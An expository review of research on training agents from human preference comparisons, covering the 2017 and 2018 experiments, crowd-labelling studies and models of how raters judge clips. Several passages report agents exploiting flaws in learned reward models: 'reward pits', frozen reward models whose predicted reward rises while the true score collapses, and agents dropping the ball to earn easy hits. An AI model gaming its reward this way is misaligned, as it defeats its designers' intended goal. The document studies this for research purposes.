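The rule for adding up a clip, which applied to both the double pendulum and the robot arm, went further than the advice to judge only visible events. It ranked staying at a middling distance from the target above being near for part of the clip and far for the rest. This ranking is correct if the penalty grows with the square of the distance. A robot that spends half the clip at distance 0 and half at distance 2 has an average penalty of 2, while one that stays at distance 1 has a penalty of 1. If the penalty were proportional to distance, the two clips would tie. The rule therefore gave contractors information about the reward function that they could not have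 worked out by watching.

The instruction to ignore lives and levels dealt with the clips' different start states. A contractor who follows it ignores how good the agent's situation is at both the start and the end of the clip, and so judges by partial return, the total reward collected during the clip.

An agent that was already dead when a clip began counted as average play, because the mistake had happened before the clip. Many people would call such a clip bad, and that rating would teach the reward model to penalise whatever appears on the screen after a death instead of the play that led to it. A clip counted as definitely bad only if it might contain a frame of the death itself. The rule is approximate, because a clip without any points is below average in a game where average play earns points.

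Contractors were also told to choose a pendulum that was visible and still up over one that had left the screen. Without this rule, a cautious contractor might have answered "can't tell" and wasted the pair.

Playing each Atari game for five minutes beforehand taught the contractors the task, which no explanation of the algorithm could have done. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post announcing the results, warned that people who don't understand the task well may give less helpful feedback.

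### Human labels against the oracle's

Agents trained on 700 human labels performed nearly as well as agents trained by reinforcement learning on the true reward in all eight robot tasks, although training on the labels was less stable. Depending on the robot, human labels were between half as efficient and just as efficient as labels from a program that never made a mistake.

The Atari games were harder, and in several of them even agents trained on synthetic labels did worse than agents trained on the true reward. Agents trained on human labels mostly did as well as those trained on the same number of synthetic labels, or slightly worse. Often, 5,500 human labels gave about the same results as 3,300 synthetic ones, or 40% fewer.

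Christiano and colleagues suggested that contractors made mistakes, that different contractors labelling the same run were inconsistent, and that they worked at an uneven pace. Pace matters because contractors are meant to judge many comparisons early and fewer later, so that their answers cover everything the agent does. If a contractor answers a large batch in one sitting, too many of the labels cover what the agent was doing at that time. On Hopper, one contractor departed from the usual schedule, and the agent's progress became irregular. A rater who understood the algorithm would have had a reason to keep to the schedule, so not understanding it may have done some harm here, though stricter booking of shifts would probably have solved the problem just as well.

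Inconsistency between raters is still a concern. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) suggests that crowd-sourced labels may mix several preferences, which the algorithms it tests may not capture well.

Some of the apparent inefficiency may also come from raters wanting something other than a high return. In a user study for *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of a robot with each clip's true return printed above it. In some pairs, most of them still preferred the clip with the lower return because the robot in the other looked clumsy or indirect. Such answers count as errors when raters are compared with an oracle, even if they accurately reflect a preference for graceful movement.

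### Ant, Enduro and Q*bert

On the walking robot Ant, human labels clearly beat synthetic ones. The researchers had instructed contractors to prefer a robot that was standing upright, then one whose centre was higher, and to use speed to the right only as a tiebreaker between robots that were both upright or both not. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful for learning. The contractors' advantage therefore came at least partly from a rule the researchers had written. Synthetic labels based on the same rule might have done equally well, but Christiano and colleagues report no such test.

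Enduro is better evidence that the raters themselves contributed something. Their instructions were only that passing cars was good and being passed was bad. An agent that drives at random rarely passes anyone, so it had almost nothing to learn from when it trained with the oracle or the true reward. The contractors also credited progress towards passing a car, which gave the agent intermediate steps to learn from. The resulting agent played about as well as DQN, a different reinforcement learning algorithm, does when it trains on the score.

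In Q*bert, the agent trained on human labels never learned to beat the first level, while an agent trained on synthetic labels eventually came close to the level of ordinary reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues suggested that short clips of Q*bert can be confusing and hard to evaluate. In a 1.7-second clip, a jump onto a new block can look much like a jump onto one that has already changed colour. The contractors had played the game, so they probably knew its aim, but they lacked context. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote in DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* that the system "failed to work at all" in a couple of games like Q*bert and Breakout.

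### Clip length, single frames and early questions

Christiano and colleagues chose the clip length by timing raters. Raters took a while to understand the situation in very short clips, so cutting a clip below one or two seconds saved little time. For longer clips, judging time grew roughly in proportion to length, and the researchers aimed for the shortest length at which this was true. Longer clips were significantly more helpful per comparison but less helpful per frame, and in Atari they were often easier to judge because they gave more context.

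Different start states probably account for part of this fixed time, since a rater has to take in two unfamiliar situations for every answer. A shared start would reduce that to one, but the researchers did not measure how much time this would save.

The researchers also trained reward models for the robots on single steps instead of clips. Performance differed greatly, and they concluded that matching the results from clips would take significantly more comparisons. These tests used 700 synthetic labels from an oracle. Lack of context doesn't affect an oracle's labels, so the result shows only that a single step carries less information than a clip. The loss would presumably be larger with human raters.

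The researchers preferred comparisons to numerical scores because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them. On the robots, reward models trained on synthetic comparisons also worked much better than ones trained on exact synthetic scores, while in Atari neither was consistently better. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) gave examples of unstable scores. Fifty people gave feedback on agents in real time, and the same person sometimes gave very different scores to stretches of nearly identical behaviour at least 100 time steps apart. Those examples don't show how consistently the same people would have compared clips.

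Another test, also with synthetic labels, collected every comparison at the start of training, so the reward model learned only from the behaviour of an untrained agent. It captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, some agents trained this way avoided losing points but never tried to score and kept the same rally going indefinitely.

This result helps explain why raters can manage without understanding the algorithm. If they keep answering questions during training, they only have to recognise an endless rally as poor play when it appears in a clip. To answer all the questions in advance, they would have to foresee which loopholes an agent might find, which takes some knowledge of how it learns.

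### The backflip, and who taught it

In the best-known result of the 2017 experiments, the Hopper robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. The agent practised for about 70 hours of simulated time. OpenAI reports that its researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for the same trick, and that the resulting flip was much less elegant. The researchers also trained a robot called Half-Cheetah to move forward on one leg, and an Enduro agent to stay level with other cars instead of passing them.

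These were the only tasks without an existing reward function, so they come closest to the practical use of the method. But Christiano and colleagues gave the feedback for all three themselves. DeepMind's announcement cites the backflip as an example of what feedback from a non-expert can achieve, but the paper does not support this. The backflip shows that a person can use comparisons to teach a behaviour that is hard to specify, but not that someone who knows nothing about the algorithm can do so.

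### Limits of the 2017 design

Time constraints also led one author to label two of the eight ordinary robot tasks, Reacher and Cheetah. The evidence about contractors therefore comes from six robot tasks and seven Atari games, with one run for each.

A single run is weak evidence of the size of a difference. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten training runs with identical settings and different random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's chance events. The researchers split the runs into two groups of five, whose average learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016). They used the HalfCheetah robot and an algorithm called TRPO, which the 2017 preference experiments also used. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a 2021 analysis of Atari results by Agarwal and colleagues, in which more than half of the comparisons between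 equally good methods, with five runs per task, showed a difference that didn't exist.

Rahtz, who rebuilt the 2017 system on his own, had the same trouble. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018), he reports that when he repeated a successful run in his simplest environment, where the agent moves a dot to the centre of a square, the same settings worked in only one of three attempts. His published code, *learning from human preferences*, trained one agent to play Pong using synthetic labels and another to stay level with other cars in Enduro using human labels. These results confirm that the method works outside the original laboratories, but Rahtz describes no test with raters who didn't know the algorithm.

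So the reported advantage of human labels on Ant, or the 40% figure for Atari, could change considerably if someone repeated the runs. The broader finding that agents learned substantially on most of the thirteen tasks is more secure, because luck is unlikely to explain success on so many.

The experiments show that training can succeed despite different starts and raters who don't know the algorithm, but they make it hard to say why it succeeded or how much either condition affected performance. Christiano and colleagues never ran the same task with matched starts, and they never gave the same task both to raters who knew the algorithm and to raters who didn't. The author's labels for Reacher and Cheetah don't provide that second comparison, because no contractor labelled those robots. The researchers also report no run without the instructions.

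*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review of preference-based methods from 2012 to 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of their proposed algorithms on people other than themselves. In the paper's study, eight participants rated segments instead of comparing them. They often gave different ratings to behaviour with similar true returns, but agents trained on their ratings performed only slightly differently from agents trained on simulated ratings.

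### Contractors and an expert player, 2018

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents that first imitated an expert game tester's recorded games and then learned from contractors' comparisons of clips. The contractors had no experience of reinforcement learning. As in 2017, the clips lasted 1.7 seconds, and the researchers told the contractors to judge only the outcome visible in the clip. The full schedule was 6,800 comparisons per game, about nine hours of work at the researchers' rate of 750 an hour.

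The nine games included six from the 2017 experiments and three that are hard to explore: Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In most games, agents trained on human labels performed about as well as agents trained on synthetic ones. They did better only in Beamrider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. In Pong, they improved significantly when contractors gave more labels.

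Labels that match the oracle's do not always produce an agent that plays well. The researchers also compared their best synthetic-label set-up with an agent that learned from the same demonstrations and the true score. In Seaquest, the agent trained on synthetic labels scored 500, while the agent trained on the true score scored 12,400. Part of the problem was that an oracle gives the same label whether one clip is ahead by 1 point or by 90. But in Pong and Private Eye, the agent trained on synthetic labels scored higher.

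To find out where human labels fell short, Ibarz and colleagues plotted the learned reward against the game score. Reward models trained on synthetic labels followed the score reasonably well in most games, so poor fitting was not the main problem. In Q*bert, the human-trained model missed small differences, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, but its total over 1,000 steps followed the score well. This suggests that answers about brief, confusing clips can still produce a usable reward, and that the failure of 2017 was not inevitable. However, the demonstrations may also have helped the agent past the first level.

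In the three games where contractors did worse, their idea of good play differed from what the score rewarded. In Montezuma's Revenge, they punished deaths, which cost no points, and the agent became passive. Random labelling mistakes also hurt performance. Most pairs of clips in this game contain no points, so few labels are informative, and each wrong one probably matters more. In Pong and Breakout, contractors prioritized hitting the ball, and the agent learned to sometimes drop it to get an easy hit when play restarted.

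The 2017 guide for Breakout lists hitting the ball first among its examples of good play. If the 2018 contractors saw the same text, they may have been following instructions.

The labels also show that the annotator preferred clips in which the agent seemed to explore in particular directions. A pupil would take such encouragement from a coach as a hint to continue, but the reward model turns it into a score for whatever is on the screen, which the agent can collect again and again. Ibarz and colleagues call the results "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behaviour.

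This is the clearest sign in either experiment that not knowing the algorithm can do harm. A rater who knew that the agent would try to repeat every approved moment as often as possible might have been slower to approve a step in a promising direction. But Ibarz and colleagues didn't test informed raters, and they cite earlier work arguing that people are bad at shaping rewards in general. Raters' same habit of rewarding progress had helped in Enduro the year before.

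The reinforcement learning algorithm may explain why it helped there. Ibarz and colleagues used DQN instead of A3C, which the 2017 experiment used, and compared the two using synthetic labels and no demonstrations.

| Game | A3C, 5,500 labels | DQN, 6,800 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 20 | 100 |
| Enduro | 0 | 1,600 |
| Pong | 20 | 19 |
| Q*bert | 13,000 | 5,800 |
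| Seaquest | 1,200 | 1,000 |

In Enduro, A3C learned nothing from the oracle, while DQN learned to play well. The 2017 contractors had apparently made up for a weakness in A3C. So whether a rater's encouragement helps can depend on the algorithm being trained, and a contractor has no way of knowing which algorithm that is.

Continued labelling offers some protection against agents that exploit flaws in the reward model. When Ibarz and colleagues froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent on it, the agent learned to exploit the model in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Its predicted reward rose while its true score collapsed. They found no persistent exploitation when labelling continued throughout training, because raters could mark the behaviour down in new comparisons once it became common. But this works only if the rater disapproves of the behaviour. A contractor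 who thinks that hitting the ball matters more than scoring will keep approving of clips in which the agent hits the ball.

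## Crowd labels checked against a scoring program and against specialists

The experiments of 2017 and 2018 judged contractors mainly by how well the trained agent performed. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) examined the answers themselves by having 50 people compare every pair of clips and checking the majority's answer against a synthetic oracle's. In the first round of labelling, the raters often disagreed, yet agents trained on their labels performed better than agents trained on the oracle's. By the last round, the raters agreed much more, but agents trained on their labels performed worse than the oracle-trained agents.

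### Fifty raters for every pair

The agent controlled a simulated two-legged robot that had to stand, walk or run. It began with 1,000 random steps and 9,000 steps of exploration without a goal. The researchers then collected ten rounds of comparisons, one every 20,000 steps. Each round had 200 pairs per task. The reward model used 100 of them, so an agent learned from 1,000 labels in total.

Raters could prefer either clip, call a tie or answer "cannot tell". The majority answer became the label, but the researchers discarded a pair if the majority could not tell. They discarded at most 27 pairs in any round.

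The 2,033 participants came from 46 countries and gave an average of 138 answers each, or about 280,000 in total. The instructions told them what counted as success in the task and asked them to consider only what they saw in the clips. For walking, the researchers reused the 2017 instructions. The recruitment platform kept participants anonymous, so we don't know how many understood reinforcement learning, but probably very few did.

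Metcalf and colleagues averaged their results over ten training runs, each with a different random selection of the labelled pairs, whereas each human result from 2017 came from one run. But the 280,000 answers were only enough for one set of labels per task, so the averages do not show how much a different crowd would have changed the results.

### Better agents from labels that raters disputed

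In the first round, the agents had not yet learned anything about their tasks, so the crowd and the oracle could label the same clips for all three tasks. The researchers then trained agents for 20,000 steps on each set of labels. The returns below are relative to those of an agent trained on the true reward for the same number of steps.

| First round | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd's label matches the oracle's | 71% | 75% | 58% |
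| Relative return with the crowd's labels | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Relative return with the oracle's labels | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |

The crowd's labels gave better results in every task. A relative return of 1.01 does not mean the agent could run, because the agent it was compared with was also a beginner.

To measure how far raters agreed with each other, Metcalf and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa,

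$$\kappa = \frac{\bar P - \bar P_e}{1 - \bar P_e}.$$

Here $\bar P$ is how often two raters give the same answer to the same pair, and $\bar P_e$ is how often they would do so by chance. If half of all answers are "left" and half are "right", chance agreement is 50%. A kappa of 0.1, roughly the level in the first round, then means that two raters agree 55% of the time, and a kappa of 0.45, the level in the last round, means that they agree about 73% of the time.

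The last round came at step 190,000, and the agents then trained for another 310,000 steps without new labels.

| Relative return | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd's labels, up to the last round | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Oracle's labels, up to the last round | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Crowd's labels, after the last round | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Oracle's labels, after the last round | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

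The crowd's early lead was brief. Averaged over the whole labelling period, the crowd's and the oracle's labels produced practically equal results. After that period, agents trained on the oracle's labels did better in all three tasks. The gap was by far the largest in standing, where the crowd-trained agents barely improved.

### Ties as information

Metcalf and colleagues attribute the crowd's early success to ties. The crowd labelled many pairs of clips as ties, while the scoring program labels a pair a tie only when both clips have exactly the same return, which never happened in the first round.

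Early clips mostly show a robot moving at random. If one clip has a return of 3.01 and the other 3.00, the oracle labels the first as better, and the reward model learns to treat the difference as meaningful. With the true rewards, the Bradley-Terry formula would give a 50.2% probability that a rater prefers the first clip. A tie, which is recorded as 50%, is much closer to that than the oracle's 100%.

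Ties also make the crowd look less accurate than it was. Every tie counts as a mismatch with an oracle that never ties, so the 58% match for running does not mean that people preferred the worse clip in the other 42% of pairs. *AlignDiff* (Dong, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of ties with a similar walking robot. Crowd workers judged which of two clips showed faster movement, and their answers matched the measured speed 86% of the time, or 97% when answers of "equal" were left out. For torso height, leaving out those answers raised the match from 84% to 98%. Most of the mismatches were therefore ties rather than wrong choices.

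Metcalf and colleagues did not test their explanation directly. They could have let the oracle call a tie when two returns were close, or removed the ties from the crowd's labels and retrained. Their other results are mixed. Ties were about equally common in all three tasks in the first round, but the crowd's advantage ranged from 0.05 in running to 0.18 in walking. In the last round, ties were still as common as preferences in walking and running but had become rarer in standing, where the crowd-trained agents fell furthest behind. One would expect this if ties help, but three tasks are too few to establish a pattern.

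### Why the crowd fell behind

Metcalf and colleagues suggest that the later gap arises because people struggle once the agent is good, since both clips then look close to the target behaviour. This is plausible, but it fits poorly with the rise in kappa, which they interpret elsewhere in the paper as a sign that labelling became easier, possibly because more pairs contained one clearly better clip.

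Agreement with the oracle is also inconclusive about whether poor late labels caused the gaps. In the last two rounds, it fell for walking, as that explanation predicts, but rose slightly for standing and running. Standing should not have had the largest gap if poor late labels were the cause.

The timing suggests another explanation. The gap opened when labelling stopped, and the agents then trained on a fixed reward model for more than half of the run. That gave them time to exploit its errors, as some agents with frozen reward models had done in the 2018 Atari experiments. The crowd's reward models may have had more errors to exploit, since Metcalf and colleagues conclude that these models generalised less well to unseen behaviour. If so, the answers in the last round need not have been worse than earlier ones. The reward model had learned from all ten rounds, and the experiment cannot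 separate the effect of the last labels from the effect of having no more of them. An extra group of agents with continued labelling would have helped to separate the two.

The scoring method also favoured the oracle. The scores came from the same reward function that produced the oracle's labels, so the crowd-trained agents would get no credit for anything people valued that the function didn't measure. The scores can also miss obvious failures. In an example from Metcalf and colleagues, an agent trained on the crowd's labels for walking was running instead, with both of the robot's feet leaving the ground at the same time.

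Whether human or synthetic labels seem better can depend on whether a person or a program scores the finished agents. Dong and colleagues trained robots to adjust attributes such as speed or jump height on request, then asked 424 evaluators to order three videos by the attribute. With their own method, evaluators ordered the videos correctly 85% of the time when the robot had learned from human labels and 74% when it had learned from synthetic ones. But the score on an automatic measure, based on the learned model of each attribute, was higher for synthetic labels (0.525) than for human ones (0.465).

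### What a majority of 50 hides

Majority voting may explain much of the puzzle. In the simple case of two possible answers, if all pairs are equally hard, a kappa of 0.1 means that about 66% of people favour the same clip in each pair. A single rater would pick the less popular clip about a third of the time, but a majority vote of 50 such raters would pick the more popular one about 98% of the time. The reward model learned only from the majority's answers, so the disagreement that kappa measures had little effect on its training labels.

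This limits how far the study's results apply to ordinary labelling. The 2017 contractors did not vote on each pair, and few projects can afford 50 answers for every label. Metcalf and colleagues did not train agents on single raters' answers, so they cannot say how much worse the early results would have been without the vote. Statistical methods that estimate each rater's reliability are a cheaper way to combine answers.

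A majority vote also discards information. A 26 to 24 split and a unanimous decision give the same label, although the split suggests that the two clips are nearly equal. Using the share of votes as the label would preserve this difference. A majority vote cannot correct a mistake that most raters share.

### Training only on pairs that raters agree about

To test whether low agreement is a reason to discard a pair, Metcalf and colleagues trained agents on the 100 first-round pairs with the highest agreement, on the 100 with the lowest and on a random 100.

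| Pairs used for training | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

The pairs with the most agreement gave clearly worse results than random pairs in standing and walking. They did slightly better in running, but the difference was within the variation between runs. The pairs with the least agreement gave the worst results in every task. The two selected groups would probably have differed more if they had not shared 27 pairs. This overlap was unavoidable because only 173 of the 200 pairs had usable labels.

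One likely reason is that people agree most about obvious pairs, such as an upright robot next to one on its back. After training on a few of these, the reward model gains little from more. Harder pairs help it learn finer differences, even though their labels are less certain. The test covered only the first round, when most pairs were hard to judge, so selecting pairs by agreement might work differently later in training.

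### Crowd workers with examples and filters

Metcalf and colleagues relied on numbers to correct raters' mistakes. In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) instead trained their raters and removed the careless ones to build a public collection of labelled behaviour from 30 tasks. They hired about 100 crowd workers aged 18 to 45, none of whom had experience in reinforcement learning or robotics research.

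The workers learned a good deal about the tasks without knowing the learning algorithm. For each task, they received written rules and five example comparisons that the researchers had analysed in detail. Before judging an Atari game, they had to play it for at least ten minutes, twice as long as the 2017 contractors.

To find out which measures mattered, the researchers labelled segments from a simulation in which a car turns left at a junction. They then collected crowd labels in three ways: with the task description alone, with the examples added, and with both the examples and a filter. The filter mixed in questions the researchers had already answered, and it discarded labels from work below a set accuracy. The researchers also checked labels along the way and rewrote unclear instructions. Each measure improved accuracy significantly, and with all of them, the crowd agreed with the researchers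 98% of the time.

That figure is high partly because of how the test worked. Filtering out raters who disagree with the researchers raises agreement with the researchers, whether or not the researchers are right. The task also left little to personal judgement, because the crowd had learned to apply the researchers' rules. Raters were to prefer a car that reached the finish, then one that stayed on the road without colliding, then the faster one, and they could call a tie if average speeds differed by less than 0.2 metres per second. Five sets of 100 labels from one driving task cannot show how well crowd labelling would work where the rules are harder to write down.

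Unlike the 2017 instructions, some of these favoured clips that began in a better situation. In a task where a robot hand hammers a nail into a board, workers were to prefer a clip in which the nail was already fully in over one in which the hand was still driving it in, even though the hand in the preferred clip may have done nothing. In a maze, if both robots were making progress, workers were to compare them by their distance from the target, which also favours whichever started closer. The hammer rule picks the right clip if the true reward counts every moment that the nail is in, but the wrong one if it counts only the act of driving the nail in. The workers did not need to understand these consequences, because the researchers had chosen the rule for them.

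Workers could choose only left, right or equal, and the rules allowed "equal" for any pair they could not decide. A pair that lacked context could therefore be recorded as two equally good segments, whereas the 2017 method would have dropped it.

### The same labels under different algorithms

Yuan and colleagues compared the crowd's labels with labels that a program generated from the task's reward, which they said could count as expert labels. They collected 2,000 crowd comparisons per task and trained agents only on existing recordings of behaviour, an approach called offline reinforcement learning. The table gives average scores over nine sets of recordings of simulated running and hopping robots, where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert level. IQL, CQL and TD3BC are offline learning algorithms. Each reward model was either a simple neural network or a transformer, which can take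 the order of events into account.

| Algorithm and reward model | Program's labels | Crowd's labels |
|---|---|---|
| IQL, simple network | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| IQL, transformer | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| CQL, simple network | 50.9 | 50.1 |
| CQL, transformer | 52.1 | 55.7 |
| TD3BC, simple network | 74.8 | 51.9 |
| TD3BC, transformer | 63.3 | 71.8 |

With IQL, the crowd's labels and the program's led to almost the same results. With TD3BC, the crowd's labels led to much worse results than the program's under one reward model and better results under the other, even though both reward models used the same crowd labels. So an agent's poor performance does not prove that its raters judged badly. These results are averages over three training runs for each set of recordings, and some varied widely between runs.

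In all five Atari games, agents trained on the crowd's labels had higher average scores than agents trained on the program's labels. Yuan and colleagues suggest that people notice details that simple reward functions miss. But in Boxing, Enduro and Pong, the differences were much smaller than the variation between runs. The clearest advantage was in Breakout, where agents scored 33.5 with the crowd's labels and 3.0 with the program's, though an agent trained on the game's own score reached 79.9. In Q*bert, where human labels had failed in 2017, agents scored about 11,300 with the crowd's labels, 8,200 with the program's labels and 11,000 when trained on the game's score.

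These successes are not directly comparable with those of 2017, because an offline agent learns from recordings that may already contain competent play. It can do fairly well by copying them even if its reward model is poor. Yuan and colleagues used recordings of moderately skilled play rather than expert play, because they thought an agent trained on expert play would only need to imitate it well. This reduces the problem but probably does not remove it.

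The driving results are more interesting because the crowd's labels were compared with a reward function that the researchers had refined over several attempts. It combined eight rewards and penalties for events such as collisions, lane changes and reaching the goal. On average, agents trained on the reward function succeeded in 70% of drives, and agents trained on the crowd's labels succeeded in 71%. In the left turn, the rates were 53% and 70% respectively. The people who provided the labels had no background in the field, but they were applying rules written by people who did.

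### Agreement depends on the question

Some qualities are easier to agree on than others. Dong and colleagues hired 100 crowd workers to compare clips of about three seconds on one attribute at a time, rather than judge which clip was better. For the walking robot, the attributes were speed, torso height, stride length, preference for one leg and "humanness", or how much the robot moved like a person.

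Each worker had labelled different pairs, so the researchers could not compare the workers' answers directly. They invited workers back, and three agreed to label the same 100 pairs. The table shows how often all three gave the same answer.

| Attribute | All answers | Leaving out "equal" |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 84% | 99% |
| Stride length | 81% | 93% |
| Leg preference | 79% | 97% |
| Torso height | 77% | 91% |
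| Humanness | 72% | 86% |

Humanness came last by both measures. Dong and colleagues attribute this to humanness being abstract and to people having different personal standards. But with 100 pairs, the 72% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way, so the gap between humanness and torso height could easily be due to chance. The three people who volunteered for a second round are also too few to generalise from, and they may have been more careful than the rest. The percentages are not corrected for chance, so they cannot be compared with the kappas from other studies.

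A second result supports the idea that humanness is harder to learn from people. Dong and colleagues trained a model to predict the crowd's answers and varied the number of labels. Cutting the training set from 3,200 labels to 800 lowered the model's accuracy on humanness from 88% to 79%, while its accuracy on the other attributes changed by little more than one percentage point. Apparently, a model needs more labels to learn a quality that people judge by different standards.

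No instrument measures humanness, so we cannot tell whether a rater in the minority made a mistake or had a different idea of human movement. The labels were still useful. When robots trained on them moved at three levels of humanness, evaluators put the videos in the right order 83% of the time, compared with 17% expected from guessing.

### Raters with and without experience in AI

This last test also allowed a rare comparison between evaluators with and without AI experience. All 424 reported whether they had any before seeing the videos, and Dong and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the two groups (p = 0.89).

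This fits the claim that raters can judge behaviour without knowing how the agent learned it, but the evidence is limited. People with AI experience do not necessarily understand a particular learning algorithm. Finding no significant difference between the groups also does not prove that they were equally good, especially without a margin of error. Finally, the evaluators ranked finished behaviour by one defined attribute, and their answers were not used for training. The comparison therefore could not reveal any advantage of knowing how a program will use an answer, such as greater caution about approving a merely promising step.

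### Comparisons that only steer exploration

Another way to cope with unskilled raters is to limit the damage from wrong answers. *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* (Balsells, Torne and colleagues, 2023) describes GEAR, a system that guides a robot's exploration using comparisons from remote, non-expert raters, collected through the crowdsourcing service Amazon Mechanical Turk.

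The raters compare two situations instead of two segments of behaviour, and say which is closer to the goal. They judge the difference between situations, which is a distraction in the usual method. They have to know the goal and recognise progress towards it, but do not have to assess the robot's actions.

From the answers, the system fits an estimated distance $d(s,g)$ between any situation $s$ and the goal $g$, using a Bradley-Terry formula in which the smaller distance is more likely to win. It then picks a sub-goal from the situations that the robot has already visited. A second model, which needs no human input, rules out those that the robot probably cannot reach from where it is. The system chooses among the rest with probability

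$$p(g_{\text{sub}}) = \frac{\exp\big(-d(g_{\text{sub}}, g)\big)}{\sum_{s'} \exp\big(-d(s', g)\big)}.$$

With two candidates at estimated distances of 1 and 2, the system chooses the closer one 73% of the time. If the raters have the order wrong, it still tries the better one 27% of the time. When the system finds no reachable candidate, the robot explores at random.

The robot learns its skills from its own attempts, not from these answers. It treats whatever situation it reaches as if that had been the goal, and learns from the actions that led there. If it sets out for the sink and ends up at the table, the attempt becomes an example of how to get to the table. A wrong comparison can send the robot to a useless place, but it cannot create a permanent source of reward there, like the "reward pits" in the 2018 Atari experiments.

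GEAR takes the idea of using comparisons only to direct exploration from an earlier method, *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (2023). Balsells and colleagues describe that method as resilient to infrequent and incorrect feedback, but it needed a reset after each episode, and its tests were mostly in simulation or on simple tasks. GEAR removes the resets by having the robot alternate between heading for the goal and returning to its starting position.

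The design protects best against scattered mistakes. If most raters share a misconception, such as thinking that a robot on the wrong side of a wall is close to its goal, the system will keep choosing sub-goals there and may make little progress. Success with this method is also weaker evidence that raters judge well than success with the 2017 method, because this method depends less on correct answers.

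### Examples or knowledge of the system

A driving study comes closer to separating knowledge of the task from knowledge of the system. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge routes planned by driving software in unusual and difficult traffic scenes. For each scene, annotators saw the planned route and the route an expert driver had taken, then answered yes, no or not sure when asked whether the plan added any danger. Both routes began in the same situation, so differences in the starting point could not affect the comparison.

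Three researchers on the project and two people outside it labelled 151 scenes. The researchers gave the same answer in 79% of scenes, with a kappa of 0.71. The other two were less consistent. Sun and colleagues report that those two had difficulty using lines drawn on camera images to predict how the car would move, and so had trouble anticipating danger.

Only one of the three researchers knew the reasoning behind the labels, the full list of 32 dangers and how the team trained a model on the answers. The other two at first gave noisier labels, closer to those of the non-researchers. The gap shrank substantially after the team added more examples to the instructions to clarify how to compare the two routes, when to count a possible future danger and when to answer "not sure". Sun and colleagues conclude that annotators do not need to know how the system works, but do need examples of what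 it should count as dangerous.

The conclusion is reasonable, but the study does not establish it. The researcher who knew how the system worked also knew the list of dangers best, so it is unclear which kind of knowledge made that person's labels more consistent. The two researchers who improved were still specialists in driving software. There was no time to give the non-researchers the same training, and Sun and colleagues caution against concluding from their results that lay people cannot do the work. With only two non-researchers, even a large difference could reflect the individuals more than their background.

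In two of the scenes that Sun and colleagues use to illustrate disagreements, some reviewers took the road to be one-way, or wide and free of oncoming traffic, and so saw no danger in drifting left. The interface played back only the preceding second of driving, which gave them little chance to correct that impression. In two other scenes, reviewers thought a drift towards traffic cones or across a double yellow line was too small to matter, or missed it because they had not zoomed in. More context or a closer look could have prevented these mistakes, but explaining the software would not have.

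## How people compare segments, and whether teaching them the algorithm's assumptions helps

A rater needs some rule for turning everything that happens in a segment into one judgement. The standard reward model treats each answer as a judgement of partial return, but nobody tells raters this. If most raters use another rule, their answers will depart from the algorithm's assumption in a consistent direction, and collecting more answers or taking a majority vote can't correct that. Two overlapping teams studied this problem, first measuring which rule people follow without being taught one, and in a later paper trying to teach them a rule.

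### The rule people follow untaught

In a 2022 paper, Knox and colleagues had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compare short drives by a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. The van gained 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ended the task. It lost 1 point for each move on ordinary road and 2 on brick. It also gained a point for a coin and lost one for a roadblock. The researchers designed the map so that bad driving would be easy to spot but the best move would often be hard to find. This made the test harder for the regret model, which assumes that people can tell a perfect segment from a flawed one.

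The workers learned the task in detail. The instructions expressed the points as dollars and said that the van should make as much money as possible. Each worker drove the van on practice maps that taught one or two rules at a time, then drove it twice on the map used for the comparisons. They then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move segments, answering "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell".

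Even so, many workers did not understand the task well enough. Of 143 people, Knox and colleagues removed 58 who scored too low on a test of the rules. They removed another 35 under a strict check that excluded anyone who even once preferred a drive that hit a sheep to one that did not. That left 50 people and 1,812 answers. The results therefore describe attentive people who know the task, and the exclusions show how hard it can be to find them.

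To choose the pairs, the researchers listed every possible three-move segment and paired them all, which gave nearly 30 million pairs. They sampled from these to cover a range of differences in partial return and in how far each van had improved its position. They deliberately included many pairs for which partial return and regret predict opposite answers. The main results combine pairs that shared a start state with pairs that did not.

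The table shows how well each model predicted people's answers after the researchers scaled the rewards to suit that model. The loss is the average cross-entropy per answer, so lower is better. The last column converts the loss into a typical probability that the model gave to the answer people chose.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
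| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Start value, partial return and end value, weighted freely | 0.548 | 58% |

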